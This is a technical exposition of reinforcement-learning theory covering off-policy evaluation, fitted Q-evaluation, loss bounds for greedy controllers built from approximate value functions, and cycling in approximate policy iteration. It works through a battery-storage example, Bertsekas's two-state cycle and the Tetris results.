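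The drawback of importance sampling is high variance. Suppose the battery's logging controller chooses each hour, with equal probability, between two sensible actions. It holds or charges when the battery is empty, and holds or discharges when it is full. The optimal controller always takes one particular action, so a recorded run gets a non-zero weight only if every action matches. Over ten hours, one run in 1,024 matches and gets a weight of 1,024, while the rest get zero. Over a day, one run in 16.8 million matches. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Common refinements reduce the variance, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the run unless the new controller stays very close to the old one. In a bicycle-balancing test by Zitovsky and colleagues, the first non-zero reward usually came after nearly 100 steps, and importance sampling gave almost every controller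 an estimate of zero.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this by working with single steps. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it under that name. It runs as follows:

1. Start with Q̂₀ = 0.
2. For every recorded step, compute the target c + γ Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)). The next action is the one the new controller would choose, whatever the log shows.
3. Fit Q̂ₖ to these targets by regression.
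4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then average Q̂_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the starting states.

After K rounds, the result estimates the cost of the first K steps, so K must be large enough that the discounted cost of all later steps is negligible.

Because the method can combine steps from different runs, the log has to cover only the state-action pairs that the new controller visits, not its entire runs. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by C, the largest ratio between how often the new controller visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the log. In the coin-toss log, each of the eight pairs makes up an eighth of the steps. The optimal controller uses four of them, a quarter of the time each, so C = 2. For the log of the site that never charged, C is infinite because the log contains no charging steps. The error bound grows with the square root of C for value-function methods and with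 the square root of the largest possible weight for importance sampling. For ten hours of battery operation with the coin-toss log, these square roots are 1.4 and 32.

Fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, which are hard to tune from a log. On the bicycle task, the controllers it ranked highest scored 0.24 or 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which training algorithm Zitovsky and colleagues used within fitted Q-evaluation. On a mobile-health task, the scores were 0 and 0.98. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing such choices on logs generated from a known model, where the right answer is available.

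### What the approximator must be able to represent

Fitted Q-evaluation needs more than good coverage. Each round fits new targets, so the usual guarantees also assume Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman update to any function the approximator can represent gives another function it can represent. The two-state example with predictions θ and 2θ violates this assumption, and equally weighted refits diverge there even with unlimited data and exact regression. The approximator can represent the true value function, but updating any other function it can represent gives the same nonzero value in both states, which it cannot represent. A richer approximator may make completeness harder to satisfy, because it must also represent the updates of all the added functions.

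In general, every algorithm needs some such extra condition. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a family of systems with S states and two actions in which C is at most 16 for every controller. The approximator has only two candidate functions, which include the true value function of every controller. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) recorded steps returns a far-from-optimal controller on some system in the family. S can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed log length is enough. The construction relies on logs that contain states no controller can reach. For logs that real controllers produced, the required length still grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the effective horizon. The theorems concern learning a controller, but Foster and colleagues note that the construction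 extends to evaluation.

Guarantees without completeness therefore need stronger coverage or other assumptions. LSTDQ, a long-established method, solves for the weights of a linear approximator in a single step instead of iterating. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) bounds LSTDQ's error assuming only that the features can represent the true value function. Its measure of coverage depends on which features appear in the log and on how the features change from step to step under the new controller. *Q-MMR* (2026) also avoids completeness in its main guarantee. The method learns weights for the recorded data, and the average of their squares gives a measure of coverage that can be computed from the log.

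*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, December 2025) shows that changing the regression weights can stabilize fitted Q-evaluation. As in temporal-difference learning, the instability comes from weighting states by their frequency in the log instead of by how often the new controller visits them. The method multiplies each recorded step's squared error by an estimate of the ratio between the two frequencies. With exact weights and the standard setting, each round multiplies the error by at most √γ.

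In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, this gives the first state a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.95. Each round then multiplies θ by about 0.91 instead of 1.08, and the fit converges to the correct value.

In practice the weights have to be estimated. On a randomised version of the CartPole balancing task, with 50 logs of 25,000 steps each, estimated weights reduced the mean error in the predicted value from 6.00 to 5.15 and gave the better estimate on 44 of the 50 logs. The gain was consistent, but about 86% of the error remained. The theory still requires coverage, and it assumes a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks. Even under these assumptions, the error can be large when the approximator cannot represent the true function. At the γ of 0.98 used in the CartPole test, the error of the limit can be up to about 100 times that of the closest fit.

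### Penalties for leaving the data

Using a log to choose a controller is harder than using it to evaluate one fixed in advance. Minimising predicted cost favours actions whose cost the fit underestimates, and large underestimates are most likely where the log has few records. A guarantee for plain greedy learning therefore requires the log to cover every controller that training might produce.

A common remedy adds a penalty to the predicted cost of poorly recorded actions. For a linear approximator with features φ(s, a), Jiang and Xie give the form

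b(s, a) = (κ/√n) · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where n is the number of recorded steps, κ sets the size of the penalty and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log, plus a small term that keeps it invertible. The penalty is large for combinations of features that rarely occur in the log. Suppose b is at least as large as the regression error for every state and action. Then the learned controller costs at most twice the total discounted penalty of any comparison controller more than that controller does. The log now has to cover only one good controller. With neural networks, practitioners often compute b from the features in the last layer, and the guarantee no longer holds.

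Another common penalty is log(π(a | s) / π_D(a | s)), which discourages actions that the logging controller rarely took. It applies to each action separately, so small departures can still compound over a long run, as they do in importance sampling. The logarithm also grows slowly, so an action 1,000 times as likely under the new controller adds a penalty of only 6.9 before scaling. Jiang and Xie cite work on language models in which such penalties failed to keep the learned controller within the data.

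Penalizing actions that are rare in the log can also keep a poor controller from improving. If the battery's log contains few charges and the penalty exceeds about €29 per charge, the controller never charges the battery.

### What a log can certify

A log can support a statistical bound on the cost or failure rate of the controller that produced it, provided that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. Importance sampling extends this to an untried controller if the original controller's action probabilities are known and the importance weights have a known maximum. The resulting interval is narrow enough to be useful mainly when the runs are short or the new controller differs little from the original.

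Bounds based on fitted value functions can cover longer runs and larger changes, but they depend on assumptions that the recorded data usually cannot confirm. Bellman completeness concerns functions that training may never produce. Jiang and Xie note that the coverage ratio C is generally unknown because it depends on where the new controller would take the system. A low Bellman error does not establish completeness or reveal the size of C.

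No statistic can make up for actions entirely missing from the log. If a site never charges its battery, its records look the same whether or not the battery can charge. Finding out whether it can requires outside knowledge of the battery or a trial on the real system.

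## How errors in the value function become extra cost

Suppose that V̂ is within ε of the optimal value function V* in every state. The greedy controller π built from V̂ may then cost more than the optimum, but only up to a limit. From any starting state s,

V^π(s) − V*(s) ≤ 2γε / (1−γ).

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives a short proof that tightens Bertsekas's earlier bound by a factor of γ. Let Q*(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let a* be the optimal action in s and b the greedy controller's choice.

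1. Under V̂, b looks at least as cheap as a*. Replacing V̂ with V* changes the total for either action by at most γε, so b really costs at most 2γε more than a*. In symbols, Q*(s, b) ≤ V*(s) + 2γε.
2. After b, the controller continues to be greedy instead of switching to optimal actions. If L is its largest loss in any state, this adds at most γL.
3. The loss in every state is therefore at most 2γε + γL. That includes the state where the loss equals L, so L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

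Each decision can incur up to 2γε in extra cost, and summing over the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) gives a total of up to 2γε/(1−γ). Singh and Yee also showed that if the controller's figures for immediate costs are off by up to κ as well, the numerator becomes 2γε + 2κ. For a fitted function Q̂(s, a) within ε of Q*, they showed that the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), because the error is not discounted when the controller compares actions.

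Given a performance target, the bound can be used to calculate how accurate V̂ must be to guarantee it. If the small battery starts empty at the low price, a cost target of €300 allows a loss of up to €8. At γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees this only if V̂ is within €0.44 of V* in every state, or about 0.15% of the predicted cost. At γ = 0.999, the same guarantee would require V̂ to be within half a cent.

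### A case that reaches the bound

A two-state example shows that the bound cannot be improved. In the first state, the controller can stay at a cost of 2γε or move to the second at zero cost. The second state is absorbing and has zero cost. The optimal cost from either state is therefore zero.

Now let V̂ be −ε in the first state and +ε in the second. The predicted total is 2γε − γε = γε for staying and 0 + γε = γε for moving. If the controller breaks ties by staying, it faces the same tie at every step and stays forever, at a total cost of 2γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = €1, it pays €1.98 per step and €198 in total, although V̂ is never wrong by more than €1. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that such examples exist for state spaces of any size.

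Most problems are less extreme. When the battery's value function was off by €10 in every state, the loss was €88, compared with a bound of €180.

Singh and Yee point out that in tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal, a controller may fail completely and still have a small loss. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away, each step costs €1 until the system reaches it, and γ = 0.9. Going straight to the goal costs €9.95, and never arriving costs €10.00. A controller that never arrives therefore has a loss of only €0.05, which would meet a limit of €0.10.

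### The ranking of actions

Adding a constant K to V* leaves the greedy controller's choices unchanged, so the loss is zero. The greedy bound nevertheless grows with K.

The proof also works with the range of the error, which is the largest value of V̂ − V* minus the smallest. The loss is then at most γ × range / (1−γ), and adding a constant to V̂ does not change this bound. After one sweep of value iteration from zero, the battery's values are between €272 and €288 too low. The original bound on the loss is €5,184 and the bound using the range is €144, while the actual loss is zero.

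Errors matter only if they change the order of the actions. The action gap of a state is the difference in Q* between its best and second-best actions. The gaps for the battery are as follows.

| State | Best action | Second-best action | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, €20 | Charge, €292 | Hold, €308 | €16 |
| Empty, €60 | Hold, €348 | Charge, €372 | €24 |
| Full, €20 | Hold, €272 | Discharge, €288 | €16 |
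| Full, €60 | Discharge, €288 | Hold, €312 | €24 |

An error of up to ε in V̂ can change the difference between two actions' estimated values by at most 2γε. If that is less than the gap in value between the best and second-best actions in every state, the greedy controller is optimal. For the battery, this holds for any ε below about €8.90, which is about twenty times the €0.44 that the greedy bound required. Errors of €10 exceed this limit, so they could stop the controller from charging.

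The gaps also give the exact loss. Each time a controller takes a wrong action, it loses the difference between that action's Q* and V*, and its total loss is the expected discounted sum of these differences along its own path. A site that never charges loses €16 whenever the price is low. If the price starts low, the site loses €16 now and an average of €8 in each later hour. The later losses add up to €72 after discounting, for a total loss of €88.

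Computing the action gaps requires V*, but a weaker check needs only V̂ and a value for ε. If the best action beats the second-best by more than 2γε under V̂, it is also the best under V*. Where the gap is smaller, the controller may choose wrongly, but the mistake adds at most 2γε to the total cost.

### Average error and worst-case error

The greedy bound depends on ε, the largest error over all states, but regression reduces an average, usually the mean squared error over the sampled states. A root-mean-square error of €1 over 10,000 equally weighted states allows an error of €100 in one state. With ε = €100 and γ = 0.99, the bound is €19,800.

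The theory measures error in the worst-case norm because the discounted Bellman update shrinks it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the standard argument that the update averages over possible next states, and an average of errors cannot exceed the largest one, whichever action is chosen. The update can, however, increase the root-mean-square error. Suppose the value function is wrong by €100 in one of 10,000 states and exact in the rest, so the root-mean-square error is €1. If every state leads to the bad one and the discount factor is 0.99, a single update raises that error to €99.

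An average can replace the worst case if the data cover the right states. In the proof of the greedy bound, the error at each step matters only in the states that the greedy action and the optimal action might lead to. Let ν be the distribution of states in the training sample. Suppose that, at every step of the greedy controller's path, neither action makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is under ν. Then

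average loss ≤ 2γC / (1−γ) × average absolute error under ν.

The factor C is a simple concentrability coefficient, which measures how strongly controllers can concentrate the system in states that are rare in the data. The coverage ratio for evaluating a fixed controller involves only that controller's visits, but C also involves states one optimal action away from its path.

Each round of fitted value iteration adds a new regression error. If each round adds at most ε in the worst case, the values can end up as far as ε/(1−γ) from V*, and acting greedily on them multiplies the error again. Munos proved the resulting bound on the loss, 2γε/(1−γ)², which is 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates a version with an extra term for controllers that find the greedy action only approximately.

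Munos and others later derived bounds in terms of average errors. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, sharpened them and proved similar results for policy iteration. For K rounds of value iteration, a simple case of their theorem has the form

average loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × [ √C · √E + a remainder that shrinks as γ^K ].

The loss is an average over starting states that the user chooses. E is a weighted sum of the mean squared regression error from each round, which is the quantity that regression reduces. The weights can favour recent rounds. With such weights and γ = 0.9, an error made 22 rounds before the last counts about a tenth as much as an equal error in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues therefore suggest using more samples or a richer approximator in later rounds.

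C compares the states the system may occupy after any number of steps with the states in the data. Earlier results used the largest ratio of a state's probability after those steps to its probability in the data. Farahmand and colleagues use the root-mean-square ratio under the data distribution, so a large ratio in a tiny part of the state space raises C less. They illustrate the difference with a chain of 1,000 states, uniform data and a controller that drifts towards state 1. The largest ratio approaches 1,000, because almost all the probability gathers in state 1, which has only a thousandth of the data. The root-mean-square ratio approaches √1000, or about 32. Since the bound contains the square root of C, it multiplies the regression error by about 6 with the root-mean-square ratio, compared with about 32 with the largest ratio.

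As with learning from a log, the data must cover every controller that training might produce. Calculating C also requires a model of the system, so in practice these results are more often useful for understanding which data help than for certifying a particular controller.

*Error Propagation in Dynamic Programming* (Della Vecchia and Filipović, 2026) tracks average errors in problems with a fixed number of steps, working backward from the last. Going back one step multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most √c, where the constant c plays the role of concentrability. If c is 1.1, fifty steps can multiply an error by about 11. The paper's main application, pricing American options, avoids this growth. The holder's choice of when to exercise the option does not affect the share price, so simulated price paths cover every state that can arise under any exercise rule, and c can be 1. The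 theorem bounds the error in the estimated value, not the loss from exercising at the wrong time.

### Continuous time and errors in slope

The greedy bound weakens as decisions become more frequent. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) shows, for comparison with its own method, that without discounting, a one-step controller can lose 2ε at each of N steps, or 2Nε in total, where ε is the worst-case value error. Halving the time step doubles N, which doubles the bound for the same ε. In continuous time, even a worst-case value error that shrinks to zero does not guarantee anything about the controller's performance.

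Jones and Peet (2025), in *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm*, found conditions that do give a guarantee. They study a system whose state x moves with velocity f(t, x, u) under a control u from time 0 to T. It pays a running cost c(t, x, u) and a final cost g(x). The optimal value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation:

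∂V/∂t + min over u of { c + ∇V · f } = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x).

The greedy controller chooses the u that minimises the expression in braces, so it uses the slopes of V̂ instead of its values.

The first guarantee uses the residual, which is what remains on the left-hand side when V̂ replaces V. Let δ₁ be its largest absolute value, and let δ₂ be the largest difference between V̂ and g at the final time. Then

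loss ≤ 2Tδ₁ + 2δ₂.

In the proof, V̂ is the exact solution of a slightly different problem, in which the running cost differs by at most δ₁ and the final cost by at most δ₂. The greedy controller is optimal for that problem. Any controller's total cost differs between the two problems by at most Tδ₁ + δ₂. This difference can arise once for the greedy controller and once for the true optimal controller, so the greedy controller's cost exceeds the true optimum by at most 2(Tδ₁ + δ₂).

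The second guarantee limits the loss to a constant times the sum of the worst-case errors in V̂ and its partial derivatives. The constant depends on the starting point, the horizon and the speed of the system. It can grow exponentially with the horizon unless one already knows which states the system can reach.

Jones and Peet show with a small example why worst-case slope errors matter. The state starts at x = 1 and moves with velocity xu for one unit of time, where u lies between −1 and 1. The only cost is the final position. The best controller uses u = −1 throughout and ends at about 0.37. The fitted function equals V* except for a narrow, smooth dip around x = 0.75. In their numerical test, the depth of the dip is proportional to w^0.9, where w is half its width.

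As w shrinks, the dip becomes shallower and V̂ converges to V* even in the worst-case norm. But the width shrinks faster than the depth, so the walls become steeper. When w is one millionth, the dip is only about 0.00015 deep, but its walls have slopes of up to about 320. The slope of V* never exceeds 1 along the controller's path. The controller moves down from 1, reaches the dip and stays there, because the slope on either side drives it back to the centre. However narrow the dip is, the controller ends near 0.75, at about twice the optimal cost.

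Average errors can be small despite this trap, even when they include the slope. For any finite power p, the depth can be chosen so that the average p-th power of the value and slope errors goes to zero as the dip narrows, because the steep walls occupy so little space that they hardly affect the average. An exponent of 0.9 achieves this for every p below 10, including the mean square, and larger powers need an exponent closer to 1. But the worst-case slope error grows without limit, and the second guarantee then allows a loss of up to 2.35, the full difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. Since V* increases with x in this example, restricting the approximator to increasing functions would rule out the dip.

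A controller that acts in discrete steps and compares predicted values can escape the dip if its steps are long enough. Shorter steps shrink the action gap but not the error in V̂. With steps of 0.001 time units, moving on from 0.75 lowers V* by more than the depth of the dip, so the controller leaves. It stays if the steps are 0.0001, because each move then lowers V* by less than that depth.

Large slope errors can also be harmless. In another of Jones and Peet's examples, the system can move only along one diagonal of a plane, and V̂ has ripples across that diagonal. As the ripples become finer, lower and steeper, the slope error grows without limit, but the loss goes to zero. The residual stays at zero because the system never moves in the direction of the ripples. Like an added constant, these errors do not affect any comparison the controller makes.

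### Looking further ahead

With a model of the system, a controller can plan H steps ahead and use V̂ only for the state at the end of the plan. It minimises the cost of those H steps plus γ^H V̂(s_H). If it carries out the whole plan before making a new one, the H steps act as a single decision with discount factor γ^H. The greedy bound then becomes

loss ≤ 2γ^H ε / (1−γ^H).

With γ = 0.99, ε = €1 and H = 20, this is about €9, compared with €198 for H = 1. Planning helps because discounting shrinks the error at the end of each plan and the controller uses V̂ less often.

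Most planning controllers carry out only the first action and then plan again. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* states the bound for such a controller, but its proof assumes the controller completes each plan. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to errors in the model and in planning, and specifies a controller that does not replan after its initial actions.

Planning again at every step has a weaker guarantee. It amounts to acting greedily on the function that results from H − 1 Bellman updates of V̂. Each update multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ, so the greedy bound gives

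loss ≤ 2γ^H ε / (1−γ).

For H = 20 this is about €164. Getting down to €9 would take a plan of about 309 steps.

A controller that replans can do worse than one that completes its plan, because it can keep postponing the right action. Suppose that at every step the system can either enter a new road, where it incurs no further costs, or wait one step at a cost of 2γ^H ε. Let V̂ be ε too low at the point H − 1 steps along each road and ε too high everywhere else. Waiting one step and then entering the next road has the same estimated cost as entering a road at once. If the controller breaks the tie by waiting and completes its plan, it waits once and then enters a road. If it replans, it faces the same tie at every step and waits forever, for a total discounted cost of exactly 2γ^H ε/(1−γ).

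In less contrived problems, planning a few steps ahead can help far more than either bound implies. With the price-only fit, the small battery's greedy controller never charged. Planning two steps ahead fixes this, even with replanning. The second step includes the next hour's actual bill, which a stored unit reduces by €40 on average, so the controller charges at €20 but not at €60, which is optimal. The same extra step corrects the controllers that use the function with errors of €10 and the least-squares fit that led to charging at any price.

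*Plan Online, Learn Offline* reports a similar effect on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand up from the floor. Acting greedily on a value function learned from 96 seconds of simulated experience did not work well. The robot consistently raised its body when a planner looked 64 steps (about half a second) ahead and judged each plan only by the value function at its end. The planner used an exact model of the simulated robot, which a controller for a real machine would lack.

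### Bounds that can be computed

The greedy bound and the planning bounds depend on ε, the distance to an unknown function, but the Bellman error can be computed when a model is available. Let δ be its largest absolute value over all states. Singh and Yee note that ε is at most δ/(1−γ), which turns the greedy bound into 2γδ/(1−γ)², or 19,800δ at γ = 0.99. They refer to Williams and Baird for tighter bounds of this type.

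Jones and Peet's argument also works in discrete time and gives a much smaller figure. V̂ solves the Bellman equation exactly for a problem whose immediate costs differ from the true ones by at most δ. The greedy controller is optimal for that problem, and the change in costs alters any controller's total by at most δ/(1−γ). Therefore

loss ≤ 2δ / (1−γ), and V^π(s) ≤ V̂(s) + δ / (1−γ).

The first bound is 200δ at γ = 0.99. The second is often more useful for a performance target because it limits the actual cost without requiring V*. For the battery's price-only fit, V̂ is €190 from an empty start at the low price, and δ is €30. The bound guarantees a cost of at most €490, and the actual cost is €380. The bound therefore certifies a target of €500 but not one of €400, although the controller meets both.

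The method in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* bounds the error along a run instead of in every state. It limits how far the immediate cost plus the next state's learned value may exceed the current state's learned value, apart from some slack. Summing these conditions over a run cancels all the learned values except the first and the last, so the value error contributes 2ε in total instead of 2Nε. But the bound also includes the accumulated slack, which has no limit known in advance, so the method's guarantee is not always better.

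Another computable bound uses one function that lies above V* and one that lies below it. If they are never more than ε apart, a controller greedy under either function loses at most ε(2−γ)/(1−γ), according to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). At γ = 0.99 this is 101ε. The bound based on the range of the error gives 99ε, because each function's errors all have the same sign and so have a range of at most ε.

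With finitely many states and known transition probabilities, one can compute δ by checking every state. Continuous states require an argument about the points between the checks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, use the rule

largest residual ≤ largest sampled residual + Λρ,

where Λ limits how fast the residual can change with distance and ρ is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest sample. Their bound on the value error adds three terms: the error at the final time, the horizon times the largest residual, and an allowance for paths that leave the checked region. If the dynamics come from data, the residual term must also include the largest model error multiplied by the slope of V̂. They derive a separate bound for the cost of the resulting controller.

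The whole calculation was verified on a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, using computer arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. The certified upper bound on the value error was 0.000069, and the true error was at most 0.000009. The approximator had only 25 parameters, and part of its form was fixed in advance.

Without a limit on Λ, small residuals at sampled points prove little about the value error. In another test by Kim and colleagues, a point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1, and its cost is its final distance from zero. With τ time units left, the true value function is the larger of |x| − τ and zero. The function |x| − τ satisfies the differential equation everywhere except at x = 0, even though it predicts negative distances. Every network they trained on the ordinary residual converged to this wrong function, with a sampled residual of about 0.001 and a value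 error of 0.5. The greedy controller based on this function still moves the point to zero and is optimal, but the function's predicted cost is useless for checking whether a target is met.

Kim and colleagues can detect the error by replacing slopes with differences between values at points a distance h apart, so that the defect at zero affects every point within h of it. Training still has to sample that narrow band often enough. The value error fell to between 0.07 and 0.10 when 30% of the samples were within 3h of zero, but remained between 0.41 and 0.49 without this extra sampling.

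The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Kim and colleagues trained networks on problems with up to 1,024 state variables, but there they measured accuracy at sampled points against a solution they had built into the problem. Unless a new problem of that size has special structure, a user would have neither a known solution to compare against nor a practical way to bound the residual everywhere.

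## Training that cycles between policies

The greedy bound assumes a finished V̂, but policy iteration doesn't have one until the controllers stop changing, and with an approximator they may never stop. Each round fits a value function to the current controller, then switches to the controller that is greedy under that fit. The new controller incurs different costs and visits different states, so the next fit has different target values and weights the states differently. According to the lecture notes *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, this change in state weights is an even greater source of error than building estimates on other estimates.

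### The greedy partition

The one-parameter approximator for the small battery predicts θ for a full battery and 2θ for an empty one. It allows only three greedy controllers, and the value of θ determines which one applies. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, uses the term greedy partition for the division of the parameter space into regions, each containing the parameter settings under which one particular controller is greedy. These regions depend on the system and the features, not on the fitting method.

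Policy iteration moves between these regions. Fitting a value function to a controller gives a parameter setting, and the region containing that setting determines the next controller. Training stops if the setting lies in the current controller's own region, and otherwise continues with the next controller. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many controllers, and each one determines its successor, so training that never stops must eventually cycle through the same controllers. There may be several cycles, and the one that training enters depends on the starting controller.

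For the battery, suppose temporal-difference learning fits θ on the states that each controller visits in the long run.

| Controller | Greedy when θ is | θ fitted to it | Next controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charges, uses up stored energy | below 22 | 200 | Always charges |
| Optimal | between 22 and 67 | 116 | Always charges |
| Always charges, never discharges | above 67 | 400 | The same |

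Training here always ends at the worst of the three controllers, which costs €400 from an empty battery at the low price, and it does not cycle. Even if training starts with the optimal controller, which costs €292, it moves away from that controller after one round.

### A two-state cycle

Bertsekas gives a two-state example in which training never settles. In state 1, the controller can try to stay or can leave. Trying to stay earns €1, which is a cost of −1, and succeeds with probability 0.99; otherwise the system moves to state 2. Leaving costs nothing and also leads to state 2, from which the system always returns to state 1 at no cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a controller that always tries to stay has a total cost of about −€9.9 from state 1, while one that always leaves has a cost of zero.

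The approximator predicts θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. The predicted total for leaving is therefore 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, and for trying to stay it is

−1 + 0.9 × (0.99θ + 0.01 × 2θ) = −1 + 0.909θ.

Staying looks cheaper if θ is above about −1.12. (The figure is −1.11 if the system earns the €1 only when it does stay. Bertsekas makes that assumption in this step but not in the next one, and the difference is about 1%.)

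Suppose training starts with the controller that leaves.

1. Every cost is zero, so the fit is θ = 0, which is exactly right. Zero is above −1.12, so the next controller tries to stay.
2. That controller spends 99% of its time in state 1. The fit solves −1 − 0.113θ = 0, which gives θ ≈ −8.85. The prediction for state 2 is then −17.7, twice as good as for state 1, although state 2 is really slightly worse. Leaving has a predicted total of −15.9 and staying only −9.0, so the next controller leaves.

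Training then returns to the first step and alternates forever. The fit in the second step looks respectable on average, with a root-mean-square error of about €1.40 when states are weighted by how often the controller visits them. The error in state 2 is €8.80, but it has little effect on the fit because the controller is there only 1% of the time, whereas the next controller goes there at every opportunity.

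Adding random actions during training makes the simulation visit neglected states. Bertsekas points out that it also changes the weights on the states, so some fitting methods lose their convergence guarantee.

### Chattering

Many implementations use optimistic policy iteration, which changes the controller before the fit is complete. Each iteration moves the parameters a short way towards the current controller's fit, then recomputes the greedy controller.

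In the two-state example, θ moves down towards −8.85 as long as staying is greedy. Once θ passes −1.12, leaving becomes greedy and θ turns back towards zero, but it soon crosses −1.12 again and reverses. If the steps shrink over time, as convergence proofs usually require, θ converges to −1.12 while the controller keeps switching, which Bertsekas calls chattering.

A stopping rule based on the parameters would report success. The final fit predicts a cost of −€1.12 from state 1, which matches neither controller's cost. The controller the user gets depends on which side of the boundary the last update fell, and its cost is either zero or −€9.9.

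Bertsekas, like Mehta and Meyn, advises simulating the controllers that training produced and keeping the best. In this example, doing so recovers the optimal controller. In general, it can only find the best controller in the cycle, and all of them may be poor. According to Bertsekas, switching to another method of fitting the value function seldom helps much, because it leaves the greedy partition unchanged.

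### What the bounds allow

Suppose that each fit is within δ of the true value function of the controller it evaluates, in every state. In the long run, the controllers then satisfy

loss ≤ 2γδ / (1−γ)².

The bound has (1−γ)² in its denominator because error accumulates in two ways. A greedy step based on an inexact fit can produce a controller whose loss is up to 2γδ/(1−γ) higher than its predecessor's. Each round also multiplies the loss inherited from earlier rounds by γ, but it can add up to another 2γδ/(1−γ). Over many rounds, these additions sum to the bound, 2γδ/(1−γ)².

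If training settles on one controller π, the bound improves to

loss ≤ 2γδ / (1−γ).

In that case, π is greedy under a fit to its own value function. As in the proof of the greedy bound, an error of δ can make π miss a saving of at most 2γδ at each step. At γ = 0.99, this limit is a hundredth of the first one.

Bertsekas describes the first bound as tight in theory but usually conservative in practice. In the two-state cycle, δ is €8.80 and the bound is about €1,580, while the worse controller loses €9.90.

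He also warns that convergence of the controllers is "not in itself a guarantee of good performance". The battery already shows this, and so does the two-state example with a sign changed. If trying to stay costs €1 instead of earning €1, leaving is optimal. The fits are then θ = 0 for leaving and θ = 8.85 for staying, and the boundary is at 1.12. Each controller is greedy under its own fit, so training keeps whichever one it starts with and never cycles. If it starts with staying, it keeps a controller that costs €9.90 more than leaving.

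Changing the controller only slightly in each round can prevent cycling. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) analyses conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002. Each round produces a random mixture that follows the new greedy controller with a small probability and the old mixture otherwise. This probability is small enough that the average cost, with starting states drawn from the training distribution, falls in every round until the algorithm stops. The data also need to cover only the states that an optimal controller visits, whereas the guarantee for switching fully to the greedy controller requires data covering the states that any sequence of controllers can reach.

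Conservative policy iteration can take many more rounds than full steps. If no step costs or earns more than €1, γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is €0.10, the upper bound is 648,000 rounds, compared with 47 for full steps. Scherrer reports that a fixed mixing probability such as 0.1 works well in practice, but his proof for that version needs the broader coverage. He also proposes keeping every controller that training produces and running them in sequence, which gives a guarantee similar to that of conservative policy iteration in about as many rounds as full steps need.

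### The Tetris evidence

For years, the best-known evidence of trouble came from Tetris. The controller places each falling piece and is scored by the average number of lines it clears per game. Researchers had long used the same 22 board features, such as the column heights and the number of holes. Bertsekas reported that temporal-difference methods with these features scored a few thousand lines, while random search over the 22 weights scored 600,000 to 900,000. The features therefore allowed much better play than researchers had achieved by fitting value functions.

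The random search was the cross-entropy method, which never fits a value function. It draws many weight vectors, plays games with each, keeps the best and draws the next batch around them.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, give 350,000 lines for random search with the 22 features. Thiery and Scherrer, in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, reached about 910,000 after trying several sets of features, so the upper end of Bertsekas's range may not be a comparison on the same features. Even 350,000 lines is nearly ninety times the value-based method's 4,000.

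The cause is also uncertain. Bertsekas suggests in his paper on pathologies that training was cycling between poor controllers, but he leaves the question open in his survey. Linear programming and a policy-gradient method, which do not follow the same loop, also scored only a few thousand lines with these features.

Approximate dynamic programming caught up in 2013, when Gabillon and colleagues tested a method called classification-based modified policy iteration. In each round, the method samples board positions, tries every placement in each, and simulates a few further moves. A classification step then selects the controller whose choices fall least short of the best placements in those simulations. A fitted value function estimates only what happens after the simulated moves end. The table gives the average number of lines cleared on the small board, which has 10 rows, and the full board,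 which has 20.

| Method | 22 older features, small board | 9 newer features, small board | 9 newer features, full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based policy iteration | 350 | 400 | 2,500 |
| Classifier without a value function | about 500 | 3,400 | 12 million |
| Classifier with a value function | about 500 | 4,300 | 21 million |
| Random search over weights | 500 | 3,000 | 20 million |

The newer features made a very large difference to every method except the value-based one. On the full board, that method also had a much smaller simulation budget. Gabillon and colleagues conjecture that good Tetris controllers are easier to represent than their value functions. That would explain the results without cycling, but the experiments did not distinguish between the two explanations.

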